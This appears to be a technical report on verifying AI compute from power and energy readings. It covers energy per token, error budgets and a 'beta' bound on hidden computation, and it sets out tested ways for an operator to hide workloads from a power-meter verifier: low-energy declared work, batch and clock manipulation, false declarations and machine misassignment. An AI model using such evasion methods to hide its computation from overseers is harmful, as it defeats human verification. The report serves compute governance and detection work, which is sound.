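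The tests used H100 and H200 chips and random prompts of exact length, and the models were forced to generate a set number of tokens. A small Llama model answering 16 prompts of about 4,000 tokens each used 1.19 kilojoules in total when each answer had 10 tokens and 5.93 kilojoules when each had 512. Each of the 502 extra steps generated one token per prompt and therefore took about 9.4 joules, or 0.59 joules per token. The remaining 1.1 kilojoules, about 68 joules per request, did not depend on answer length.

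As answers got longer, total energy rose but the average energy per output token fell from 7.46 to 0.72 joules. Fifty-one answers of 10 tokens would therefore use about ten times as much energy as one answer of 512 tokens, though the amount of work would look nearly the same in a log of total output tokens. The equation is an approximation over a limited range, since each step uses more energy in very long answers.

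Batch size has the largest effect in most tests. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that going from one request at a time to 64 on one H100 cut energy per output token by a factor of 43 to 47. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of 46 models in 1,858 configurations on H100 and B200 chips, found a reduction by a factor of three to five. The smaller factor is probably closer to what a reviewer would see in a busy service, since few commercial servers handle one request at a time. Chung and colleagues also found that the savings level off once a batch keeps the chip fully occupied, so an error in the assumed batch size matters less at busy hours than at quiet ones.

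Long prompts reduce the benefit of batching. In tests by Vellaisamy and colleagues with 10-token answers, a batch of 16 was 6.31 times as efficient per token as a single request when prompts had 512 tokens, but only 1.17 times as efficient when they had about 4,000. Longer prompts can also slow processing, as SGLang Team's prefill speed fell by 13 per cent when prompts grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens.

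Long answers take up memory, which forces the server to use smaller batches. Chung and colleagues compared ordinary conversation with step-by-step problem solving on the same model, Qwen 3 32B, and the same chip, a B200. Conversation used 0.151 joules per token at its largest possible batch of 512 requests. Problem solving used 0.312 joules per token at its largest possible batch of 128. When both ran at a batch of 128, problem solving still used 1.5 times as much energy per token. A service whose customers moved from chatting to harder problems could therefore double its energy per token without any hidden use.

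The reviewer also needs to know which model ran and on which chip. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) reports that energy per token rose by a factor of 7.3 between Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Energy use does not follow total size in the same way for mixture-of-experts models, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. In the study by Chung and colleagues, an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters used 3.56 times as much energy per token as a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. The same study found that, at equal response speeds, B200 chips used less energy than the older H100s in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35 per cent, but the results ranged from 82 per cent less to 53 per cent more.

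Differences in time per token can be much larger than that. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, compares H100s with Nvidia's GB200 system on DeepSeek R1. When each user receives 54 tokens per second, an H100 delivers 554 tokens per second in total and a GB200 chip delivers 6,310. At 100 tokens per second per user, which requires smaller batches, the H100 falls to 149 and the GB200 to 4,728. An H100 can therefore produce nearly four times as many tokens in an hour at the slower per-user speed as at the faster one.

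Software can change the energy and accelerator time used per token even when the chips and requests stay the same. In *TokenPowerBench*, two optimised serving programs used 25 to 40 per cent less energy per token than a basic one. Performance improves fastest on new models. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a hundredfold improvement within 26 days in tests of a newly released DeepSeek model. A reviewer who kept using the accelerator time per token from release day would have overestimated the time needed for the logged work, and a large amount of hidden work could have gone unnoticed.

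### How well a detailed model predicts the cost

Most of this variation has known causes, so a reviewer with enough detail about each request can predict much of it. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, calculate energy from the operations a chip performs and the data it moves, using published energy costs for each component. They do not adjust the model to fit measurements of the workloads it has to predict. Their results, from runs on A100 chips, were:

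| Runs | Mean error in energy | Mean error in time |
|---|---|---|
| 84 inference runs on one chip | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| 43 training runs on one chip | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| 32 inference runs on two to eight chips | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| 27 training runs on two to eight chips | 3.0% | 4.3% |

The mean error in energy rose to 9.5 per cent on 81 inference runs that another group had measured. A rival method calibrated on real chips was off by 16.1 per cent.

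The figures of 6.8 and 16.1 per cent are average absolute errors, which are smaller than standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, the standard deviations are about 1.25 times as large, or 8.5 and 20 per cent. The test conditions also favoured the model, because Karfakis and colleagues knew the batch size and sequence length of each run, fixed the clock speed in the single-chip tests and subtracted the energy the chip used while idle between steps. Logs of commercial services rarely record the batch in which each request ran.

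The errors on individual requests would partly cancel over millions of requests, since the model overestimates some kinds of request and underestimates others. For a service that mostly handles one kind of request, most of the error for that kind would remain.

The same study shows why a reviewer should not convert accelerator-hours into kilowatt-hours with a single average power. Runs whose durations matched within 10 per cent differed by a factor of up to 6.6 in energy per chip. Balancing hours and energy separately therefore provides a check that is lost when one is derived from the other, because unlogged work that barely changes one total may change the other.

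### What Google counts as the energy of a prompt

All these tests measure chips alone or in small groups. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the whole production service behind Google's Gemini assistant. They identified every model that helps answer a prompt, including those that rank or route requests, and matched the models to job and machine records. They then took readings from the machines' power supplies and recorded how long each machine was assigned to a job and how much of that time it was idle.

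To include cooling and losses in the electrical equipment, they multiplied by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total electricity to the electricity that reaches its computers:

**total energy = machine power × time allocated × PUE**

Adding this up over all machines and hours, and dividing by the number of prompts, gives the energy per prompt. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours:

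| Component | Watt-hours per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in active use | 0.14 | 58% |
| Processors and memory of the host machines | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines in reserve | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 | 8% |

When Elsworth and colleagues counted only active accelerators in the most efficient tenth of data centres, their estimate of energy per prompt fell to 0.10 watt-hours. Part of the drop came from the accelerators' own figure, which fell from 0.14 to 0.10 because busier machines use less energy per prompt. The rest came from leaving out hosts, idle machines and cooling.

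Elsworth and colleagues calculate that the energy used by active accelerators must be multiplied by 1.72 to reach the full total. A reviewer who compared a building's electricity meter with accelerator energy alone would therefore find 42 per cent of the electricity unexplained on an ordinary day. Applying a general multiplier helps only somewhat. An earlier published estimate used 2, which would overstate the service's expected consumption by 16 per cent, enough to conceal a sizeable campaign.

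The 0.24 figure is also a poor basis for calculating expected electricity use. Elsworth and colleagues averaged the energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. They chose the median because a small share of prompts, those with many tokens or served by underused models, consumes a disproportionate amount of energy. An electricity meter records all of that energy, so multiplying the median by the number of prompts would leave the extra in the residual.

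Google's method has the same limitation as DeepSeek's throughput figures. It assigns all the energy of the serving machines to the logged prompts, so if hidden requests had used 5 per cent of that energy, the average prompt would have appeared to use 0.24 watt-hours when it actually used 0.228. An outsider could not detect this without another estimate of how much energy a prompt should use.

The reviewer also has to keep the expected energy per request up to date. Google's energy per median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to model improvements and 1.4 to better use of the machines. A steady 33-fold fall over a year is about 1 per cent a day, 6.5 per cent a week or 25 per cent a month. If the log names the model behind each request, the reviewer can allow for a switch to one that uses less energy, but still needs new measurements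 to account for gradual software improvements.

### Errors in sensors, meters and scheduler records

Electricity readings are more exact than the estimates of what those readings should be. Administrators usually measure a single chip's power with Nvidia's built-in sensor, which they read through a program called nvidia-smi. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) compared the sensor's readings with those of external instruments on about 20 chips, and tested others remotely, including ten H100s. The error was roughly 5 per cent of the reading, or 35 watts on a chip drawing 700, rather than the 5 watts Nvidia had claimed.

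Most of this error comes from small resistors inside the sensor whose actual resistance differs from their rating, so it is systematic for each chip. If a cluster has 1,000 chips with independent errors of 5 per cent each, the error of their total is 0.16 per cent. If all the chips contain resistors from the same faulty batch, the error of the total stays at 5 per cent. Comparing the chips' total with an external meter would reveal this shared bias.

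The built-in sensors also have timing errors. On the H100, one setting averages power over 25 milliseconds and the default averages it over one second. This averaging makes little difference to a day's total but blurs short bursts of work. Vellaisamy and colleagues avoid the problem by reading the chip's cumulative energy counter before and after each test.

Measuring a chip's energy use is more reliable than estimating it from the maximum power the manufacturer designed the chip for. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) compared the two and found that the estimates were up to 4.1 times the measured energy. The largest gap was for a small coding model that could not keep an H100 busy.

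Less has been published on the accuracy of meters that serve whole buildings. Elsworth and colleagues give no error for their power-supply readings or for PUE. International standards for commercial electricity meters include accuracy classes of 0.2 and 0.5 per cent, but these are limits a meter must meet in a test, and the transformers that connect it to a large supply add some error. Even so, a good facility meter is likely to be far more accurate than any forecast of how much energy the machines behind it should have used.

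Better instruments cannot fill gaps in scheduler records. Because the University of Chicago's records omit the chip model, its administrators value each hour at the average for the chips installed at the time. They think this probably undervalues the work, because users compete most for the newest chips. On a cluster with equal numbers of H100s and GB200s, the chips would average 3,432 tokens per second, based on SemiAnalysis's figures at the slower service speed. Compared with the work that average implies, a job would do 1.84 times as much if it ran only on GB200s and a sixth as much if it ran only on H100s. Administrators can set up the scheduler to record chip models, but they cannot add the information to old records with any certainty.

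Reconciliation is also harder when nodes switch between inference and other work. DeepSeek, for example, assigned all its nodes to inference when daytime demand was high and released some at night for research and training. Inference use peaked at 278 nodes, and on average about 51 of those were doing something else. The token log does not account for the hours nodes spent on other work, so the reviewer has to know exactly when each node changed over. If a record placed 20 nodes in the wrong group for three hours, 480 accelerator-hours would be counted in the wrong group, equal to about 1 per cent of the day's inference.

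### Computing that has no customer log

At the largest developers, research and training take up much more than the spare hours at night. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on computing for research and development in 2024 and 1.8 billion on inference, which makes inference 26 per cent of the total. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, which relied on projections for the final quarter. They also leave out Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI models for its own products.

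The most recent split of spending for a frontier developer is for Anthropic in 2025. Epoch AI puts it at 4.1 billion dollars for research and development and 2.7 billion, or 40 per cent of the total, for inference. The inference figure is indirect and assumes that Anthropic, with a reported gross margin of 40 per cent, spent the other 60 per cent of its revenue on inference. For OpenAI, Epoch AI cites projected research and development spending of about 9 billion dollars in 2025, and reports that the 50 billion dollars planned for 2026 is roughly three times the 2025 budget. These figures imply that research and development took a little over half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, though they come from separate estimates.

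Inference therefore seems to be a growing share of the computing at both companies, but more than half of the total probably went to work that customers never see. Researchers also run models to test them, to produce training data and to let them practise tasks during training. A company may log this use in full, in part or not at all. Without a token log, the reviewer has only the scheduler's record of a job and someone's description of its purpose.

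Large training runs are easier to check because they repeat the same operations for weeks. Karfakis and colleagues predicted energy use more accurately for training on several chips than for inference. But according to Epoch AI, final training runs account for a small share of research and development computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest goes to experiments and other development work, which tend to keep chips less busy. The energy use of this work is harder to predict, and a low utilisation figure looks normal even if somebody is using the spare chip time.

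### An error budget

No published study gives sigma for a production cluster, so the figures in the following table are original estimates based on the measurements above and, where none exist, on assumptions. They are standard deviations, expressed as a percentage of a serving cluster's daily energy use.

| Source of error | Close calibration | General model | Published benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
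| Energy per logged request | 3 | 8.5 | 20 |
| Change since the last calibration | 0.5 | 3 | 13 |
| Power readings | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Hosts, idle machines and cooling | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Which machines were serving, and when | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| **Sigma** | **3.4** | **10.3** | **29.6** |

Under close calibration, the reviewer works inside the company, sees the length, cached share and batch of every request, and repeats the measurements daily on its own machines. The 3 per cent for energy per request is an assumption about what this could achieve. With a general model, the reviewer uses calculations like those of Karfakis and colleagues and recalibrates weekly. The 8.5 per cent comes from their mean error of 6.8 per cent. In the last column, the reviewer has only token totals and published tests, and updates the figures monthly. The 20 per cent comes from the rival method's mean error of 16.1 per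 cent.

The second row uses half of Google's average fall in energy per prompt over a day, a week and a month, which is probably too high for a company that changes its models less often. In the third row, the 0.5 is for a facility meter and the 5 is for a single-chip benchmark. The fourth row assumes separate measurements, an error of about a tenth in Google's 42 per cent figure for everything except accelerators, and the 16 per cent error from using the wrong multiplier. The scheduler row is a judgement, guided only by the example of DeepSeek's changing nodes.

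Sigma combines the errors as if they were independent. If every error in the middle column had the same sign, they would add up to 19.5 per cent. Energy per request contributes the most to sigma in all three columns. A perfect electricity meter would barely reduce sigma, for example from 3.39 to 3.35 per cent with close calibration.

Checking DeepSeek's totals against outside rates left a gap of 24 to 32 per cent, which is close to the sigma in the last column. This is only a rough check, because it covers a single day and machine time instead of energy. Even with close calibration, sigma is more than three times what the IAEA expects of a reprocessing plant.

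Under the 3.29-sigma rule, the smallest hidden use that a daily balance would reliably detect is 11 per cent of the cluster's consumption with close calibration, 34 per cent with a general model and 97 per cent with published benchmarks. On a service like DeepSeek's, which averages 1,814 chips, these shares equal about 200, 610 and 1,770 chips, if hidden work draws the same power per chip as the rest. Most of these errors persist from one day to the next, so balancing over a month would have limited benefit.

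These results apply only to the machines that serve customers. If a whole company divides its spending as Anthropic does, with 40 per cent going to inference, a 3.4 per cent error in inference is 1.4 per cent of all computing. If the reviewer could predict research and training use, the other 60 per cent, to within 10 per cent, which is also an assumption, that would add an error of 6 per cent of all computing. The combined sigma would be 6.2 per cent, and it would still be 6 per cent if the inference log matched inference use exactly.

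## How much hidden computation a power meter cannot exclude

The sigma of 3.4 per cent for a closely calibrated serving cluster applies when the operator is honest and the declared work takes its usual amount of electricity. A dishonest operator can make the declared work use less than usual and use the saved electricity for hidden work, so that the meter shows a normal total. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much computation an operator could hide this way from a verifier who has only a power meter and the operator's declaration. Their measure, beta, is the largest amount of hidden computation that a power reading cannot exclude, as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in the number format of the declared work. If beta is 0.1, an operator could hide computation equal to a tenth of each chip's full-speed capacity in that format.

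### Why one power reading fits many workloads

The calculation starts from a simple model of a chip's power:

**power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead**

An operation is one multiplication or one addition. Overhead is the power the machine draws whether or not it computes, such as leakage and cooling. Suppose a meter reads 280 watts and overhead takes 80, leaving 200 watts for computation. The chip could be performing 100 trillion operations per second at 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, or 200 trillion at 1 picojoule each, and the meter reading would be the same.

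The operator can change the energy per operation through the number format, the values, the supply voltage and the location of the data. Multiplying zeros, for example, takes little energy because a chip uses energy when bits flip, and few flip when the values are zero. Energy rises with the square of the voltage, which the chip raises at higher clock speeds. Fetching data from main memory takes more energy than fetching it from memory on the chip.

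Baker and colleagues expected this difficulty and wrote that a verifier might only be able to infer a "menu of options" from a chip's power, for example one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was running inference. The operator would then have to show the results of one of those options. Beta measures how far the largest option on the menu exceeds the declared one.

The calculation uses only the total energy over a period. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead examines how power changes from second to second, which can help identify what kind of work ran, but not how much.

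### The energy limit

The verifier knows the total energy and the number of declared operations. If "cost" means the average energy per operation, the total is:

**total energy = declared operations × declared cost + hidden operations × hidden cost + overhead energy**

An honest operator could have used expensive operations and had a high overhead. The verifier therefore raises an alarm only if the total exceeds the declared operations at their highest plausible cost plus the highest plausible overhead. A cheating operator runs the declared work at its lowest cost, keeps overhead as low as possible, and has the difference left for hidden work. Making the hidden operations cheap as well gives the maximum:

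**hidden operations = (declared operations × (highest − lowest declared cost) + overhead slack) ÷ lowest hidden cost**

The overhead slack is the highest minus the lowest plausible overhead energy. Now let capacity be the number of operations the machine could perform in the period, and h the share of it that declared work uses. Dividing by capacity gives the energy limit on beta:

**energy limit = h × (highest − lowest declared cost) ÷ lowest hidden cost + overhead slack ÷ (lowest hidden cost × capacity)**

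The limit rises with h because uncertainty about the energy each declared operation uses leaves room for some hidden computation. The verifier can narrow that uncertainty by checking the declared work, but these checks don't reveal how much energy the hidden work uses.

### The capacity limit

Hidden work also has to fit on the machine. Declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, even at full speed, and leaves at most 1 − h. If the hidden work uses a number format that runs gamma times as fast as the declared one, then:

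**capacity limit = gamma × (1 − h)**

Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second in fp16, a 16-bit format, and 624 trillion in int8, an 8-bit format, so gamma is 2 for hidden int8 work alongside declared fp16 work. If the declared work uses half the capacity, the limit is 2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1, because the chip can perform as many int8 operations in the free half of the period as fp16 operations in the whole period. Beta can exceed 1 for the same reason.

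Beta is the smaller of the two limits. As h rises, the energy limit rises and the capacity limit falls, so the operator can hide most where they cross. Writing the energy limit as s × h + b gives:

**h at the crossing = (gamma − b) ÷ (s + gamma)**

**highest beta = gamma × (s + b) ÷ (s + gamma)**

The operator chooses how much work to declare, so the verifier can only rely on this highest value.

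### Measurements on A100 chips

Kimpson and colleagues measured how much the energy per declared operation can vary by having an A100 multiply large matrices. They tested 60 combinations of five number formats, six kinds of values, and two places to store the data, the chip's cache or main memory. Changing the format altered the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, changing the values by 1.88, and changing where the data was stored by only 1.04. Multiplying zeros in int8 used the least energy, 0.786 picojoules per operation, and multiplying 32-bit values chosen to flip every bit used the most, 19.5 picojoules.

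The calculation of beta assumes the verifier can check the declared format. For fp16 alone, energy use ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. If the verifier could not check the format, the range would be 17 times as wide.

Idle power ranged from 62.9 watts on a cold chip to 96.2 watts just after a heavy job. Allowing for a 5 per cent meter error widened the gap to 41.2 watts, or 41.2 joules of overhead slack per second.

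To measure the energy used by hidden work, Kimpson and colleagues ran the same fp16 job for about 30 per cent of each ten-second period and added varying amounts of multiplication by zeros. Each added int8 operation used 0.53 picojoules and each added fp16 operation 0.77. The fp16 figure is close to the 0.70 that Karfakis and colleagues use in their energy model for the same chip. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given higher figures, because it would have included power that the chip draws anyway. For the calculation, Kimpson and colleagues used the lower confidence limits, 0.51 and 0.76.

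With these figures, if the hidden work runs in int8, beta reaches its maximum of 1.16 when declared work uses 42 per cent of capacity, or 131 trillion operations per second. Those operations would draw 287 watts at the highest energy per operation but only 144 at the lowest, which leaves 143 watts for hidden work. Adding the 41 watts of overhead slack gives 184 watts, enough for 361 trillion hidden operations per second at 0.51 picojoules each, or 1.16 times the chip's fp16 capacity.

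If declared work uses half the capacity, the energy limit is 1.33 but the capacity limit is 1, so beta is 1. The highest beta falls to 0.66 if the hidden work also has to use fp16, or to 0.91 if gamma and capacity come from the speeds the test programs reached instead of Nvidia's published maximums.

### A tested attack

The figure of 1.16 holds only if one operator can reach every favourable extreme at once, which may be impossible. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also built an attack and ran it on another A100. An honest run performed a set number of fp16 multiplications on values that take more energy to multiply, then sat idle. A cheating run performed the same number of multiplications on values that take less energy and used the saved energy for int8 work. The verifier would accept the cheating run if its energy stayed below the honest average plus three standard deviations.

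| Share of capacity used by declared work | Hidden work that passed, as a fraction of capacity |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 0.216 | 0.41 |

In the last case, the repeat that used the most energy stayed under the threshold by just 0.86 per cent of the honest average. The formula allows up to 0.72 at that level of declared work. One reason for the gap is that the honest run hit the chip's power cap, and its operations used 1.84 picojoules each instead of the maximum of 2.19.

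If a verifier knows the total energy and the declared format, the true maximum for hidden computation on this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16 of capacity. But even 0.41 overstates how much useful work the attack could have hidden, because the hidden operations used only 0.54 picojoules each, about as little as multiplying zeros. The same researchers measured at least 2.53 picojoules for an operation in a real language model. At 2.53 picojoules per operation, the same energy would have been enough for hidden work of about 0.09 of capacity.

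### How further checks and assumptions lower the bound

Beta falls as the verifier learns more about the declared work or assumes more about the hidden work. Each row of this table keeps everything in the rows above it:

| What the verifier adds | Effect on the formula | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted meter and a check of the declared format | Declared cost lies between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules | 1.16 |
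| Readings of clock speed and data location | Range of declared cost narrows | Not estimated |
| Re-execution of the declared work | Range of declared cost shrinks to 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
| Assumption that hidden work costs at least as much as a tested language model | Lowest hidden cost rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 |
| Assumption that the chip is never cold | Overhead slack falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

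Re-execution lets the verifier measure the energy used by the declared work on its own machines, but the operator's machines may use a different amount. Energy measurements on three more A100s matched the originals to within 2 to 3 per cent, and Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 picojoules. They have not measured how much energy use differs between kinds of chip. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules, beta would be about 0.54.

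*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) says the bound "tightens sharply" once the verifier can re-run the declared work, but this holds only if the verifier also knows the operator's clock speed. Otherwise the operator can run the declared work at a lower voltage than the verifier did. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the clock on their machines, so they estimate from the literature that voltage varies by about 10 per cent either way. Energy per operation would then vary by a factor of (1.1 ÷ 0.9)², or about 1.5, and beta would stay near 1 even if the verifier re-ran the work. The chip could report its clock speed in a form the verifier can authenticate, the facility could lock the clocks, or an antenna could pick up the clock's radio emissions, but according to Kimpson and colleagues, none of these methods is ready for use.

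The next reduction, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that the hidden work is useful, which rules out multiplying zeros, an operation that uses little energy. To find a more realistic energy figure, the researchers took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, converted it to int8 and ran it on real text. It used 2.54 picojoules per operation in one configuration and 3.21 in another, and the calculation uses the lower confidence limit of 2.53. They stress that this is not a minimum for useful computation in general, so an operator with a more efficient model or program might hide more.

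The order of the rows affects how much each step seems to contribute. With the language-model cost but no re-execution, the formula gives a beta of about 0.40, and neither step alone brings beta below a third.

The last row excludes the idle power of a cold chip, because a chip that works throughout the period can't be cold. Overhead still accounts for about 70 per cent of the remaining 0.059. A trusted direct measurement of overhead would reduce beta to 0.030.

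Kimpson and colleagues also consider a verifier who knows that the hidden work uses fp16. With re-execution, this lowers beta from 0.34 to 0.23. They argue that assuming fp16 is reasonable for training a frontier model, which is unlikely to succeed in int8. The assumption is poor for hidden inference, which often runs in 8-bit formats.

### If the meter or the declaration is false

All these figures rest on two assumptions: that the operator cannot falsify the meter reading, and that the declared work really ran.

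If some electricity bypasses the meter, the hidden work it powers is limited only by capacity. A meter that consistently reads low can also hide work. On a chip drawing 400 watts, a 5 per cent error conceals 20 watts, enough for hidden language-model work that uses about 2.5 per cent of capacity. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the meter against the cooling equipment and the heat the building gives off, since nearly all the electricity chips use becomes heat.

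A false declaration is worse, because the operator can use all the energy of the missing work for something else. Suppose the operator declares work that would use 42 per cent of capacity and runs none of it. The verifier would accept enough energy use to run hidden int8 operations at about 2.06 times the chip's fp16 capacity. The chip can run int8 operations at only 2 times its fp16 capacity, so the operator could use the entire machine for hidden work.

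Baker and colleagues describe several ways to overstate declared work. An operator could report a job more often than it ran, submit code containing operations the machine never ran, or declare model outputs that a cheaper method could have predicted. They consider the unused operations hardest to detect. In an inference log, an operator could get a similar effect by reporting cached tokens as newly processed. More than half of DeepSeek's input tokens came from its cache on the day it described, so the overstatement could be large.

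### What changes for inference

The matrix multiplications in these tests kept the chip's arithmetic units busy. Prefill does the same, but decode usually leaves them idle while data arrives from memory, as measurements in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) confirm. Kimpson and colleagues did not test decode. The location of data changed energy use by only 4 per cent in their tests, but they expect it to matter much more for work limited by memory.

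A rough calculation shows that decode can leave most of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. In each decoding step, the chip reads the model's weights once and uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition per request in the batch. An A100 can read about 2.04 terabytes per second. With two bytes per weight and a batch of eight requests, this read speed limits decode to 16 trillion operations per second, or 5 per cent of the chip's fp16 capacity. A chip that decodes all day is fully occupied according to the scheduler, but h is 0.05 and the capacity limit is 1.9.

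Other work can use much of this spare capacity. *RAPID-Serve* (Masood, Gaur and Jayasena, 2026) reports that matrix multiplications typical of decode, taken from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, ran almost as fast on 40 to 50 per cent of the compute units in AMD's MI300X chip as on all of them. When prefill and decode competed for memory, attention slowed by at most 2 per cent in prefill and by 2 to 5 per cent on average in decode, though matrix multiplications in decode slowed more. An operator might therefore process hidden prompts alongside declared decode with little effect on customers.

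The meter would register the extra work. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a chip designed for decode, reports that an H100 drew 90 per cent of its rated power in prefill but only 34 per cent in decode with small batches. The verifier would therefore have to rely on the energy limit, and the cost of decode is much less certain than the cost of the tested multiplications. Karfakis and colleagues put the energy of reading one byte from an A100's main memory at about 105 picojoules. Counting only these reads and the arithmetic, the cost per operation depends on how many requests share them:

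| Requests in the batch | Energy per operation, picojoules |
|---|---|
| 1 | 106 |
| 8 | 14 |
| 16 | 7.3 |
| 64 | 2.3 |

These estimates leave out the stored results that the chip must load for each request. *RPU* likewise found that operations on an H100 used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy in small-batch inference as in work that keeps the arithmetic units busy.

An operator could exploit this by declaring small batches and running large ones. Suppose it declares batches of eight requests that occupy an A100 all day. Reading weights at full speed takes about 214 watts. If the operator runs batches of 16 instead, it finishes in half the time with half the reads, reducing average power by 107 watts. At 2.53 picojoules per operation, that is enough to power hidden work using 0.14 of the chip's capacity, more than twice 0.059. A trustworthy record of which requests shared a batch would rule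 this out.

Clock speed is also easier to exploit in decode. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports that fixing the clock at a lower speed saved up to 32 per cent of decode energy while reducing throughput by less than 1 per cent. The token log would therefore look almost the same, whereas in work limited by arithmetic a lower clock slows the output, which the verifier might notice.

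Hidden decode has less spare capacity available, because it needs the same memory bandwidth as declared decode. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), batching doesn't remove the bandwidth limit on attention, the step that uses stored results from earlier tokens, because each request has its own results to load. But a hidden request that joins a declared batch doesn't need a separate read of the weights. It might therefore use less energy per operation than the 2.53 picojoules measured for separate language-model work, in which case the bounds of 0.071 and 0.059 would no longer hold.

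### From one chip to a data centre

All of these measurements come from single A100s, and Kimpson and colleagues give no formula for a whole facility. They read energy from the chip's own counter, whereas a verifier's external meter would include power conversion and possibly cooling and host machines, all of which add to the overhead slack. An extra 47 watts of slack per chip would double the lowest beta to about 0.12. Google's figures for Gemini imply that host machines use about 43 per cent as much energy as the active accelerators, or roughly 170 watts for a 400-watt chip. A little over a quarter of that would double the lowest beta.

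An operator with several machines can also hide work by misreporting which machine ran which task. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server can perform either 100 units of task A or 200 of task B in a given period, and a second can perform either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator runs B on the first server and A on the second, completing 200 units of each task, but declares that the first ran A and the second ran B, completing only 100 of each. This hides half the work, although each server's declaration is plausible on its own. Baker and colleagues propose rejecting declarations that assign work to machines this inefficiently.

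### Beta and sigma

A beta of 0.059 cannot be compared directly with the sigma of 3.4 per cent for an honest, closely calibrated operator, because beta is a share of the operations a chip could perform and that sigma is a share of the energy a cluster uses. At 2.53 picojoules per operation, hidden work at a beta of 0.059 uses about 46 watts per chip, or nearly 12 per cent of an A100's rated power of 400 watts. This happens to be close to the 11 per cent of energy use that a balance with a sigma of 3.4 per cent reliably detects.

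Sigma is a statistical error, from which the verifier can calculate a probability of detection and a rate of false alarms. The verifier cannot calculate either from beta, which is the most that an operator could hide by making every choice in its own favour. Longer observation reduces random errors in the residual but leaves beta unchanged, because the operator can make the same choices every day.

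Suppose a serving cluster normally uses 100 megawatt-hours a day for the work in its log, with a standard deviation of 3.4 megawatt-hours, and the verifier sets the alarm at 105.6. If the operator adds 11.2 megawatt-hours of hidden work and changes nothing else, the alarm has a 95 per cent chance of going off. If the operator first reduces the energy of the declared work to 80 megawatt-hours, it can add 20 megawatt-hours of hidden work and keep the expected total at 100. The chance of an alarm is then 5 per cent, the same as on a day with no hidden work.

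The relevant figure therefore depends on who is hiding the work. An employee who secretly runs extra jobs on a cluster but cannot change its clocks, batches or number formats raises energy use above its usual level, and sigma determines whether the increase is detectable. An operator that controls all of these can offset the increase, so a verifier has to allow for beta. The verifier also needs a margin for meter errors, since Kimpson and colleagues assume that random noise averages to zero. With a meter sigma of 0.5 per cent, the 3.29-sigma rule adds a margin of about 7 watts on a 400-watt chip, which raises the lowest bound from 0.059 to about 0.067.

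## Experiments that recognise undeclared work from power and chip readings

The beta of Kimpson and colleagues limits how much hidden work a chip could do, but changes in the chip's power draw can also indicate what kind of work it is doing. Four studies from 2026 tested detectors based on this idea. All four looked for hidden training, because the agreements the detectors are meant to support would restrict training. None tested hidden inference with the same model that the operator openly serves, which is the case that matters most for a usage log.

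Training is recognisable because it includes steps that inference lacks. Both start with a forward pass, in which data go through the model. Training then runs a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Finally, an optimiser update changes the parameters. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of this update, so power drops briefly. When many chips train one model together, they also pause about once a second to exchange results, so the power of the whole group rises and falls together.

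Averages can miss these differences. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) calculated how many operations a chip performs per byte of data it moves, for 286 ways of running a model without training it. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range typical of training. The detectors therefore rely mainly on how readings change over time.

### Sensors and data

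Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings from Nvidia's built-in telemetry, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe called a Rogowski coil around a GPU's power cables. The coil picks up the magnetic field of the changing current, so a verifier can own it and read it without the operator's software. Kimpson used the same kind of probe. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by Kimpson and colleagues, simulated a single meter for a whole data centre.

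| Study | Sensor | Hardware | Data | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip telemetry, once a second | Nine types of Nvidia GPU, up to eight at a time | 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours | 3.06% of 30-second windows without training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe, 10 million readings a second | One H200 | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings of 5 seconds | Included in the 3% of ordinary recordings put in the wrong class |
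| Kimpson | Current probe, 200,000 readings a second | One H200 | 62 runs, 23.4 hours | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility meter, 20 readings a second | None | 200 simulated five-minute traces each of training and inference | Set at 1% of five-minute windows |

### Classifiers fitted to forbidden work

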